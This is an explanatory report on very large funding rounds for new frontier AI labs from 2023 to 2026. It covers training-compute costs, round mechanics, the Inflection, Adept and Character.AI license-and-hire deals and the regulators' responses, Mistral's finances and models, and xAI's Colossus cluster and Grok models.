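# Very large early funding rounds and the new frontier AI labs, 2023–2026

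## What a frontier model costs and how a startup pays for it

From 2023 on, investors put hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars into young companies that wanted to build AI models as capable as those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of these companies had no product when they raised the money. The best known are the French company Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, and a larger group followed in 2026. The industry calls such research-led startups "neolabs". Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in several, counts more than 40, which together raised about $40 billion in three years.

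These companies aim to build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at a given date. The established labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta) were all building large models before 2023. Knowing what a frontier model costs helps in judging whether the new companies have become serious competitors, or whether their money has mainly moved researchers and chips from one company to another.

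### The cost of a model

Most of the money goes on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) attributes 47–64% of the development cost of several leading models to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. Without the equity that employees receive as pay, the staff portion falls to 19–33%. A startup can pay researchers partly in equity but usually needs cash for chips. Labs also spend money on data. They license text, pay experts to write and grade examples, and use existing models to generate more, which takes more compute.

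A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Passing one token through the model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these "active" parameters are counted.

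Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by dividing them by the number of useful operations a chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for such estimates, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of that because chips wait for data and for one another. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% of the peak for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. For the full H100, 40% is a reasonable assumption, which gives about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per chip-hour.

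The rental price is harder to pin down because it changed a lot during 2026. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a survey of buyers and sellers. By mid-October, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rates then slipped in November, when sellers had servers they could not rent out, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. The estimates below assume $2.50 per chip-hour for every lab. At that price, one chip costs $21,900 a year, and $2 billion rents about 91,000 chips for a year (114,000 at $2 per chip-hour). Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the estimates are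 probably too high for labs that have them.

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost roughly $550,000 on today's chips. A hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 42 million chip-hours, and cost $105 million. The run would take five weeks on 50,000 chips.

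But the $105 million covers only the final training run. The lab also has to pay for small-scale experiments, failed attempts and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for just 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares. At those ratios, the research compute for the invented model would cost $470 million to $1.1 billion in total. Adding cash salaries brings this to roughly $0.6–1.6 billion, not counting the cost of running the model for users. The estimate is crude because it combines ratios from different companies and years, but it explains why founders with no product ask for a billion dollars.

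In principle, a lab behind the frontier can skip the exploration by copying what already works, from published papers, from rumor or by training on a leading model's outputs. It should then spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Scarcity can also push a lab toward cheaper methods, as it did at China's DeepSeek. But testing whether a new method works at scale itself takes a lot of compute, as the research group Epoch AI has pointed out.

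Once a model is on sale, the lab also pays for the chips that run it for users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That year the company took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, with close to half of the spending going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. These financial figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which took them from accounts made public through the press.

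Unlike an ordinary software company, a frontier AI startup hires expensive researchers, signs for a cluster and experiments for a year or more before it has anything to sell. Chip owners also want long commitments. SemiAnalysis found that smaller labs mostly have contracts of one to three years, though some now sign for more than four and pay over 20% in advance. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that prices under five-year contracts are between a quarter and just under half of those under three-to-six-month deals. An established lab can sign for five years far more easily than a startup with eighteen months of cash.

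Revenue from a finished model has also become less certain. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of using AI models plunged over 2026 while the cost of renting chips rose. He attributed the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A new lab that finished its first model in late 2026 had paid more for chips than it would have a year earlier, and could not charge as much for the model.

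### How a funding round works

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. Suppose the founders of an invented company, Tern, own all 8 million of its shares. Investors agree that Tern is worth $400 million before they invest, which is the pre-money valuation, and put in $100 million. At that valuation each existing share is worth $50, so the investors receive 2 million new ones. Tern is now worth $500 million, the post-money valuation, because it has the same prospects as before plus $100 million in the bank. The founders still own 8 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, which investors call dilution.

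A year later Tern raises $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. Each share now costs $400, and the new investors get 2.5 million of them, a fifth of the company. The founders drop to 64% and the first investors to 16%. But the stake the first investors bought for $100 million is now worth $800 million on paper, even though Tern may not have sold anything yet.

The amount a startup needs to raise can also push up its valuation. Founders who need $1 billion for chips and won't sell more than a fifth of their company need investors to accept a post-money valuation of at least $5 billion. If Tern's investors had valued it at only $1 billion before the deal, their $1 billion would have bought half the company. A very high valuation for a company without a product therefore partly reflects how much it needs to spend on chips, and is weak evidence that anyone has measured what the company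 can do.

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, usually before it has revenue, and the Series A normally comes next. Seed rounds used to run to a few million dollars. In 2026 some passed a billion. A mega-round is any single private round of $100 million or more. In January 2026 such rounds took over 40% of all the money going into seed and Series A deals, according to a Crunchbase count in Garfinkle (2026), in *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*. (That is a share of the dollars. The share of deals was surely far smaller.)

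Venture capital alone seldom covers frontier-scale compute, so labs often also raise money from chip makers and cloud companies, especially Nvidia. When a lab will spend much of the money on the investor's own products, the arrangement is called vendor financing. If a chip maker invests $500 million in Tern and Tern spends $400 million of it on that firm's chips, the chip maker recovers most of its cash as sales and still owns part of Tern, while Tern gets chips it could not otherwise have afforded. But neither the investment nor the sale shows that outside customers want what Tern makes. Cloud companies can also help without buying shares. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a large cloud company signs the lease on a data center and sublets the chips to a lab that lenders would not trust on its own.

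### The field in early 2023

OpenAI led in early 2023. It had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and released GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in March. Google had more researchers than OpenAI and designed its own chips. In April it merged its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind. Meta gave researchers the parameters of its Llama models in February, and Anthropic released its first Claude model in March.

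In 2023, the cloud companies were choosing AI startups to back. Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI since 2019, announced a further investment in January that press reports put at $10 billion. Google took a stake in Anthropic around the same time, and in September Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Google and Meta funded their own labs with advertising revenue.

Radical Ventures recalls that frontier AI seemed closed to prospective founders until the middle of 2024. The sums seemed too large, the best researchers worked for a handful of employers, and the obvious chip suppliers had each settled on a lab. Radical's own figures make the argument about money look weak in hindsight. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, a fraction of what neolabs have raised since. The argument about chips remains stronger.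 Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. At $2.50 an hour per H100, the 2023 fleet would rent for $2.3 billion a year, which a very well-funded startup might just manage, and the 2025 fleet for $38 billion. OpenAI pays less than that because it has long contracts.

### Anthropic as the precedent

Investors who back a new lab usually have Anthropic in mind. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI to start it in 2021. Like OpenAI, they believed that models would keep improving as they grew larger and trained on more data, but they wanted to put more weight on safety. Before it had a product on the market, the company raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $580 million in April 2022 in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto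 exchange FTX collapsed later that year.

The bet paid off so well that it influences every later pitch. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $87 million in January 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The company filed to go public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It therefore seems to have used only about $10 billion of investors' money, though it has also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of future compute.

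It is unclear how far Anthropic's precedent applies to later startups. Its founders left OpenAI when the best public model was GPT-3, and $704 million was a large sum relative to the cost of matching it. A team that started in 2024 or 2025 had to catch up with labs whose compute was growing several-fold a year. The precedent also rests on a single company, which succeeded.

### What would count as a serious competitor

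A serious competitor trains its own near-frontier general models, can pay for the next generation, and decides its own direction. Each of these criteria needs a test that a lab could fail.

To meet the capability standard, the lab must have trained a general-purpose model from scratch that performs as well on independent tests as the world's best model did about a year earlier. A year is a generous margin in this field, so failing to meet the standard is informative. Adapting another company's model does not count, and neither does excelling at a single task.

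The compute test is whether a lab owns or has contracted enough chips, and has the cash or revenue to keep paying for them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 615,000. The margins of error are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. A sensible floor is 100,000, about what OpenAI had two years earlier. That many cost $2.2 billion a year and would be more than enough for the hypothetical model above, but a lab with only that many could not keep up with the leaders for long.

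A lab's independence depends on who decides what it trains and releases. A lab can rent its chips and still be independent, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. It is not independent if a company with a rival model, or a supplier it cannot replace, has the final say, or if its leaders have left for such a company. Share structure is one indication of who decides. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the general vote, a trust with no financial stake will elect most of the board, and business partners will mostly own non-voting shares.

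With these tests, the two accounts of what the money did lead to different predictions:

| What to measure | The money enlarged the field | The money redistributed what was there |
|---|---|---|
| Labs that pass all three tests | More than the four established labs, and the newcomers keep passing | Still four, or newcomers that pass briefly and then drop out |
| Researchers | Founding teams stay, and the new labs train people from outside the industry | Founders leave established labs and are back at one within a year or two |
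| Chips | Entrants' contracts pay for data centers that nobody would otherwise have built | Entrants outbid other renters for chips already installed |
| Models | Entrants release their own models within a year of the frontier | Entrants release nothing, or adapt models that others trained |

The evidence on chips is the hardest to interpret because nobody can observe which data centers would have been built anyway. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found that buyers had already booked all the capacity due before late summer, so a chip that went to a neolab was unavailable to someone else. But over a few years, high rents encourage more building. The movement of researchers can also mislead. Anthropic began with seven people changing employers, and in 2021 an observer with only the staffing records would have called that redistribution.

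## 2023 and 2024: Mistral and the first well-funded startups

Anthropic had raised $704 million before it had a product. In June 2023 a younger company, Inflection, raised almost twice that in a single round. Two other American startups, Adept and Character.AI, had also raised very large rounds that spring. By August 2024 the founders of all three had gone to work for Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The French company Mistral started later and with much less money, and it still trains its own models.

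### Three American startups

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. They wanted to give everyone a "personal AI". Their chatbot, Pi, came out in May 2023 and offered friendly conversation and advice more than help with work. In June, Inflection announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion. The Decoder's *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, and others for generative AI* (2023) gives the valuation as $4 billion.

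Suleyman said most of the money would go on a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting that many would cost about $480 million a year. The round was partly vendor financing, since Nvidia made the chips and Microsoft was Inflection's cloud provider.

Inflection's models were respectable. The company said that its first matched GPT-3.5 and that Inflection-2.5, released in March 2024, came close to GPT-4 on standard tests with less than half the training compute. GPT-4 was then a year old, so by its own figures Inflection was about a year behind the frontier when it gave up that same month.

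Adept wanted to build models that operate software for people by clicking and typing. Its founders included David Luan, formerly of OpenAI and Google. It raised $65 million in 2022 and another $350 million in March 2023 at a valuation of more than $1 billion. It released two small open-weight models in 2023 and a larger one, Fuyu-Heavy, in January 2024. Adept ranked Fuyu-Heavy third in the world at handling images and text together, but it never had a widely used product.

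Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built. The company trained its own models for a site where people could talk to invented characters. In March 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million round at a $1 billion valuation, which brought the total raised to $193 million. That total would cover the rent on fewer than 9,000 H100s for a year.

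The three companies had different weaknesses. Inflection could not find enough users. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) compared UK web visits to 14 chatbots in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the most detailed public account of any of these deals. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, came tenth in February 2024, with under 5% of visits and hardly any growth. Character.AI came third with 5–10%, behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and ahead of Microsoft's Copilot. But most of its users paid nothing, and every conversation used computing power.

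All three also needed more money for their next model than for their last, and none had the revenue to cover it. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to fund Inflection's model development. Adept said that continuing would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Dominic Perella, who ran Character.AI after its founders left, told the *Financial Times* in October 2024 that frontier training had become extremely hard to finance even on a very large startup budget. Microsoft, Adept and Perella all had an interest in making the exits look unavoidable, but the gap in compute supports their account. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ended 2023 with nearly five times the compute of the cluster Inflection had planned.

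### How the deals of 2024 worked

Each of the three companies ended its attempt with a license-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup. American law requires companies to report large acquisitions of shares or assets to the government before closing them. Job offers and non-exclusive licenses usually don't have to be reported, so the large company can act at once. The license fee gives the startup cash to pay its investors.

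Microsoft announced the first of these deals on March 19, 2024. According to the CMA, it had five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to almost the whole team. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
- Microsoft took a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring, in return for a payment.
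- Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened its terms.
- Some of the departing engineers would give Inflection technical support for a while.

Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes first reported the price in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*, and put the staff at 70 people. Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* breaks the price down into $620 million for the license and $33 million for the waiver. The figure of more than $1 billion also includes the pay packages of the people who moved. Excluding those packages, Microsoft paid over $9 million per employee.

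Microsoft wanted Inflection's people rather than the company itself. It told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The license let the people it hired carry on with what they had been building.

The investors came out slightly ahead. Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Greylock and Dragoneer were among those due to receive 1.5 times their investment. Fast Company's source said that this applied only to the first round, and that investors in the second round were guaranteed $1.10 per dollar. The public figures don't fully match these terms. The first round was about $225 million, so repaying it at 1.5 times would take roughly $340 million, close to the $380 million Inflection expected to pay out. Repaying the whole second round at $1.10 per dollar would have taken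 $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Microsoft was itself an investor in that round, and part of the round reportedly came as cloud credits, which may explain some of the gap.

Amazon followed in June, licensing Adept's models, data and agent software and hiring Luan and his co-founders. It also hired about two-thirds of the staff, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. According to press reports, Amazon paid around $330 million and investors roughly got their money back. Luan went on to run an Amazon lab that builds agents.

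The Google deal, in August, was the most expensive. Google took a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's models, rehired Shazeer and De Freitas, and hired about 30 of their 130 colleagues. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion, and investors received about two and a half times the 2023 valuation. Google then made Shazeer, who had been away for less than three years, one of the technical leaders of Gemini, its main family of models.

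All three startups survived the deals but changed their businesses. Inflection turned to corporate customers under a new chief executive, Sean White, who described the change in Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). It has since returned to consumers. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced Pi Journeys, an assistant for stages of life such as becoming a parent, and said that its products run on "custom fine-tuned models". Fine-tuning means adapting an existing model, which costs far less than training a new one. Character.AI kept most of its users but stopped training large models from scratch, and it now builds on open-weight models from other companies. After lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025. What remained of Adept planned to sell agent software based on its existing models, but little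 has come of it.

### What regulators did

The CMA rejected Microsoft's argument that hiring people is not a merger. It reasoned that in a field where technology quickly goes out of date, the team is the core of the business, so acquiring a team with its know-how can count as acquiring the business. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Pi was about as capable as its rivals, but the other companies hardly monitored it and could easily copy its distinctive emotional tone. No potential business customer that the CMA heard from had found anything that made Inflection's models more attractive than better-established ones.

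That finding is useful evidence on whether the early funding created competitors. Inflection had $1.5 billion, a strong team and a model near GPT-4, but the CMA, which had access to internal documents, concluded that its disappearance would make little difference to competition. The evidence had gaps because the visit counts left out mobile apps and several rivals barely knew Inflection's products. The CMA also had to judge a two-year-old company partly on what it might have become.

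The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for the Commission to review it by itself. Seven member states asked it to step in, according to Noerr's *Aqui-hire*. On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in another case, Illumina/Grail, that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The Dutch regulator, ACM, withdrew its request for that reason, others did the same, and the Commission dropped the matter. Germany came closest to having jurisdiction, because its law can cover a purchase worth more than €400 million even if the target has few sales. *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), published by the German regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, calls the deal a de facto takeover, but the regulator closed the case because Pi had too few users in Germany.

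The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Justice Department opened one into the Character.AI deal. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) list these inquiries in a letter urging both agencies to block or reverse such deals if they break the law. By then, none of the inquiries had undone a deal, and larger deals had followed. In June 2025, Meta paid over $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. A month later, Google paid $2.4 billion to get a license from the coding startup Windsurf and hire its leaders. In December, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a license from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder.

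The FTC's chairman said in January 2026 that the agency was "beginning to examine" such deals, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In March its top antitrust official said that they appear designed solely to avoid reporting rules, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*. WilmerHale notes in *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) that the agency can already challenge deals that nobody had to report, and that it could also change the reporting rules. But an investigation after the fact can undo little, because a regulator cannot easily send seventy researchers back to a company they have left.

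### Mistral's money

Microsoft also made an agreement with Mistral in February 2024, taking a small stake and starting to sell Mistral's models through its cloud. This time the founders stayed at their company. Within three months, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024).

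Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, started Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023. Lample and Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama models. The company raised €105 million within weeks, a record seed round for Europe at the time.

| Date | Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seed | €105 million | about €240 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
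| December 2023 | Series A | €385 million | about $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
| June 2024 | Series B | €600 million, partly debt | about €5.8 billion | General Catalyst |
| September 2025 | Series C | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML |
| March 2026 | Debt | $830 million | – | Banks, including Bpifrance |
| September 2026 | Series D | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung Electronics |

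Sacra's *Mistral* names the lead investors in the first two rounds, and Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) gives the terms of the Series C. The valuations before the Series C come from press reports.

ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion of Mistral's €1.7 billion Series C and became the company's largest shareholder, according to Sacra. The investment bought a stake of about 11%. ASML is also a Mistral customer. It sells neither cloud computing nor a rival model, so it has no obvious reason to absorb Mistral's team as Microsoft did with Inflection's.

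Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, describes the company's Series D as the largest equity round ever raised by a European technology company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the Scaleup Europe Fund, a European Commission initiative, co-led the round. The €21 billion valuation was about 80% higher than a year earlier, but it included the €3 billion raised. Without the new money, investors valued Mistral at about €18 billion, roughly 50% more than a year earlier.

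Mistral borrowed $830 million in 2026 because it had decided to run its own data centers. A loan does not dilute the shareholders, and the chips can serve as security, but the company must repay it whether or not customers come. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Mistral AI Raise?* lists Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, as lead lender. According to press reports, the loan was for a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip does around two and a half times the work of an H100, so the site would equal about 35,000 H100s. Mistral has also announced a data center in Sweden and a target of 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027.

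Mensch said in February 2026 that Mistral's annualized revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year before, and that he expected more than €1 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $9 billion by December 2025.

### Mistral's models

Mistral's reputation comes from its first two models, both small and open-weight. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, beat a Llama model almost twice its size. Mixtral, released in December, roughly matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT from a year earlier. Mixtral was also an early success among open-weight models that activate far fewer parameters than they contain, so it took little compute to run for its size.

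Mistral came closest to the frontier in 2024. In February it released Mistral Large and published results that ranked the model second to GPT-4, then eleven months old, among models that developers could buy access to. Mistral Large scored 81% on a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-4's 86%. In September OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mistral released its first reasoning model, Magistral, nine months later. The larger version scored about 74% on a set of competition mathematics problems, the same as o1, but OpenAI's o3 had by then passed 90%.

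In December 2025, Mistral released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model without reasoning, unlike the leading companies' best models. It has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. On its release, it ranked second among open-weight models without reasoning on a popular site where users vote for the better of two answers. This category was narrow, because the best models of the day all used reasoning and most were not open.

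The training run was also modest. Mistral said it used 3,000 H200 chips, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. A three-month run on those chips at 40% of peak speed would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and cost $16 million. The three-month length is a guess, but the run would have to last more than twice that long to reach the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022.

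Mistral Medium 3.5, released in spring 2026, did better. It combines reasoning, coding and ordinary conversation in one model of 128 billion parameters. Mistral reported a score of 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored about the same seven months earlier, and the best model of April 2026 scored above 90%. Mistral's result is self-reported and comes from a single test, whose problems are public and may have been in the training data. Still, it suggests that Mistral was within a year of the frontier in coding. When the company announced its Series D in September 2026, its website still listed Medium 3.5 as the latest of its larger models.

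### A frontier lab or a European supplier

Some of Mistral's backers see it as a European challenger to OpenAI and Anthropic. The company trains its own general models from scratch, and its founders have not left. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral promises to use the Series D to "significantly expand" its frontier research and training compute.

Another reading is that Mistral supplies organizations that do not want to depend on American firms, and that its models only need to be good enough for those customers. The same announcement also supports this view. Mistral argues in it that the central question used to be who could build the most powerful model, and that organizations now ask how to use AI without giving up control over it. Mistral claims more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. It customizes models on their data,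 installs them on their own machines and rents them computing capacity in Europe. A defense ministry or a bank that buys for these reasons will accept a model that is a year old.

The spending fits the second reading better. If Mistral spent the whole €3 billion on renting chips, it could rent 100,000 H100s, the minimum for a serious competitor, for about a year and a half, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. The site near Paris provides about a third of that minimum, and part of it will serve customers. If the planned 200 megawatts support as many chips per megawatt as that site does, Mistral would have the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s by the end of 2027, a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

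The model results are more mixed. A pure supplier could avoid the cost of training by adapting the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, as Character.AI now does with other companies' models. Mistral still trains its own, and its coding score suggests it is still trying to keep up. It also has a commercial reason to continue, because customers worried about foreign control may not want a Chinese model either. Demand for independence therefore funds real model development, but only as much as European customers will pay for. On that budget, Mistral has stayed about a year behind the leading labs. To catch up, it would need far more revenue or a much cheaper way to train models.

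Two older companies were already selling models to other organizations. Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sold to businesses from the start and concentrated on models that run on a few chips inside a customer's own systems. Investors valued it at $6.8 billion in August 2025. Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, announced more than $500 million from German industry in November 2023, though much of that was research funding and orders rather than equity. Within a year it had stopped competing on large general models and moved to software that helps companies and governments use models from any developer. In April 2026 the two companies announced that they would combine under Cohere, with backing from Schwarz Group, the German retailer that was already Aleph Alpha's main supporter.

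## xAI, 2023 to 2026: from startup to a division of SpaceX

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI gave up when they could not pay for their next models. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had far more money and spent most of it on its own data centers. Little more than two years later, it had one of the best models in the world. A year after that, xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. All eleven of Musk's xAI co-founders had left, and most of xAI's income came from renting chips to Anthropic.

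### The funding rounds

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, his eleven co-founders were mostly researchers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. The company first reported selling shares that December, in a filing that showed $135 million raised toward a goal of $1 billion.

| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation of xAI |
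|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First reported share sale | $135 million | – |
| May 2024 | Series B | $6 billion | $24 billion post-money |
| December 2024 | Series C | $6 billion | about $50 billion |
| March 2025 | Merger with X | Shares only | $80 billion, plus $33 billion for X |
| July 2025 | Equity and debt | $5 billion of each | – |
| January 2026 | Series E | $20 billion | about $230 billion, including X |
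| February 2026 | Takeover by SpaceX | Shares only | $250 billion, including X |

The Series C and Series E valuations come from press reports. xAI sold about $37 billion of shares in just over two years. The buyers included venture capital firms such as Valor Equity Partners, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, as well as state-backed funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Nvidia became an investor in December 2024, so part of the money was vendor financing.

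Musk's other companies also invested in xAI. SpaceX reportedly put $2 billion into the July 2025 round, and Tesla put $2 billion into the Series E. No other new lab had a founder who controlled companies of that size.

### Colossus

In 2024 xAI took over an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and installed 100,000 H100s there. It said that building the cluster, which it called Colossus, took 122 days and that doubling the number of chips took another 92. Large data centers usually take years to build. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, the first 100,000 cost $4 billion, two-thirds of the Series B.

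Electricity was the main obstacle. A cluster of that size needs around 150 megawatts, and the local grid could at first supply only about 8. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a bigger connection, and used Tesla batteries to smooth out swings in demand. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents of the site, counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The turbines had no air-pollution permits. The company argued that temporary turbines did not need any, and in July 2025 the county allowed it to run 15. The turbines added to pollution in nearby neighborhoods, which already had poor air.

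A second site, Colossus II, followed in 2025, with turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Musk said in January 2026 that it had reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that it then had cooling for only about 350 megawatts. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, repeats the claim, calling xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". By the second quarter of 2026, all the sites together had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

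Share sales alone could not pay for this, so xAI also relied on loans secured by the chips. Under an arrangement reported in October 2025, Valor set up a separate company to buy up to $20 billion of Nvidia chips, with about $7.5 billion from shareholders and up to $12.5 billion in loans. The company would own the chips and rent them to xAI for five years. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders could seize the chips but would have little claim on the rest of xAI. Nvidia was to invest up to $2 billion in the company, which was set up only to buy Nvidia's products. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo lent $3.5 billion toward a first purchase of $5.4 billion.

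### Grok against its rivals

xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, eight months after the company was founded. The model scored 73% on a knowledge test, slightly above GPT-3.5 but below GPT-4's 86%. Grok-2, released in August 2024, scored 87.5% on the same test, close to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out three months earlier.

Colossus made Grok 3 possible. By xAI's account, training the model took 200 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for twelve weeks. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly fourteen times the estimate for GPT-4. The training would cost $500 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, it ranked first on the site where users vote between pairs of answers. Its mathematics results were less clear. The highest scores xAI published came from taking the most common answer in 64 attempts,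 and OpenAI employees pointed out that their o3-mini did better when each model had one attempt.

xAI's best showing was Grok 4, released in July 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on a combined index, three points ahead of the leading OpenAI and Google models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of visual puzzles designed to defeat memorization, scored it at 15.9%, nearly twice the score of the next commercial model. On independent tests, xAI, then 28 months old, had matched or beaten every established lab. OpenAI's GPT-5 narrowly passed Grok 4 a month later. In November, Grok 4.1 took first place on the voting site but lost it to Google's Gemini 3 within a day.

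SpaceX says in the prospectus that Grok reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, faster than any other leading developer's models. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how good xAI was at research. OpenAI and Anthropic had to find out which methods worked, and much of that was already known when xAI started.

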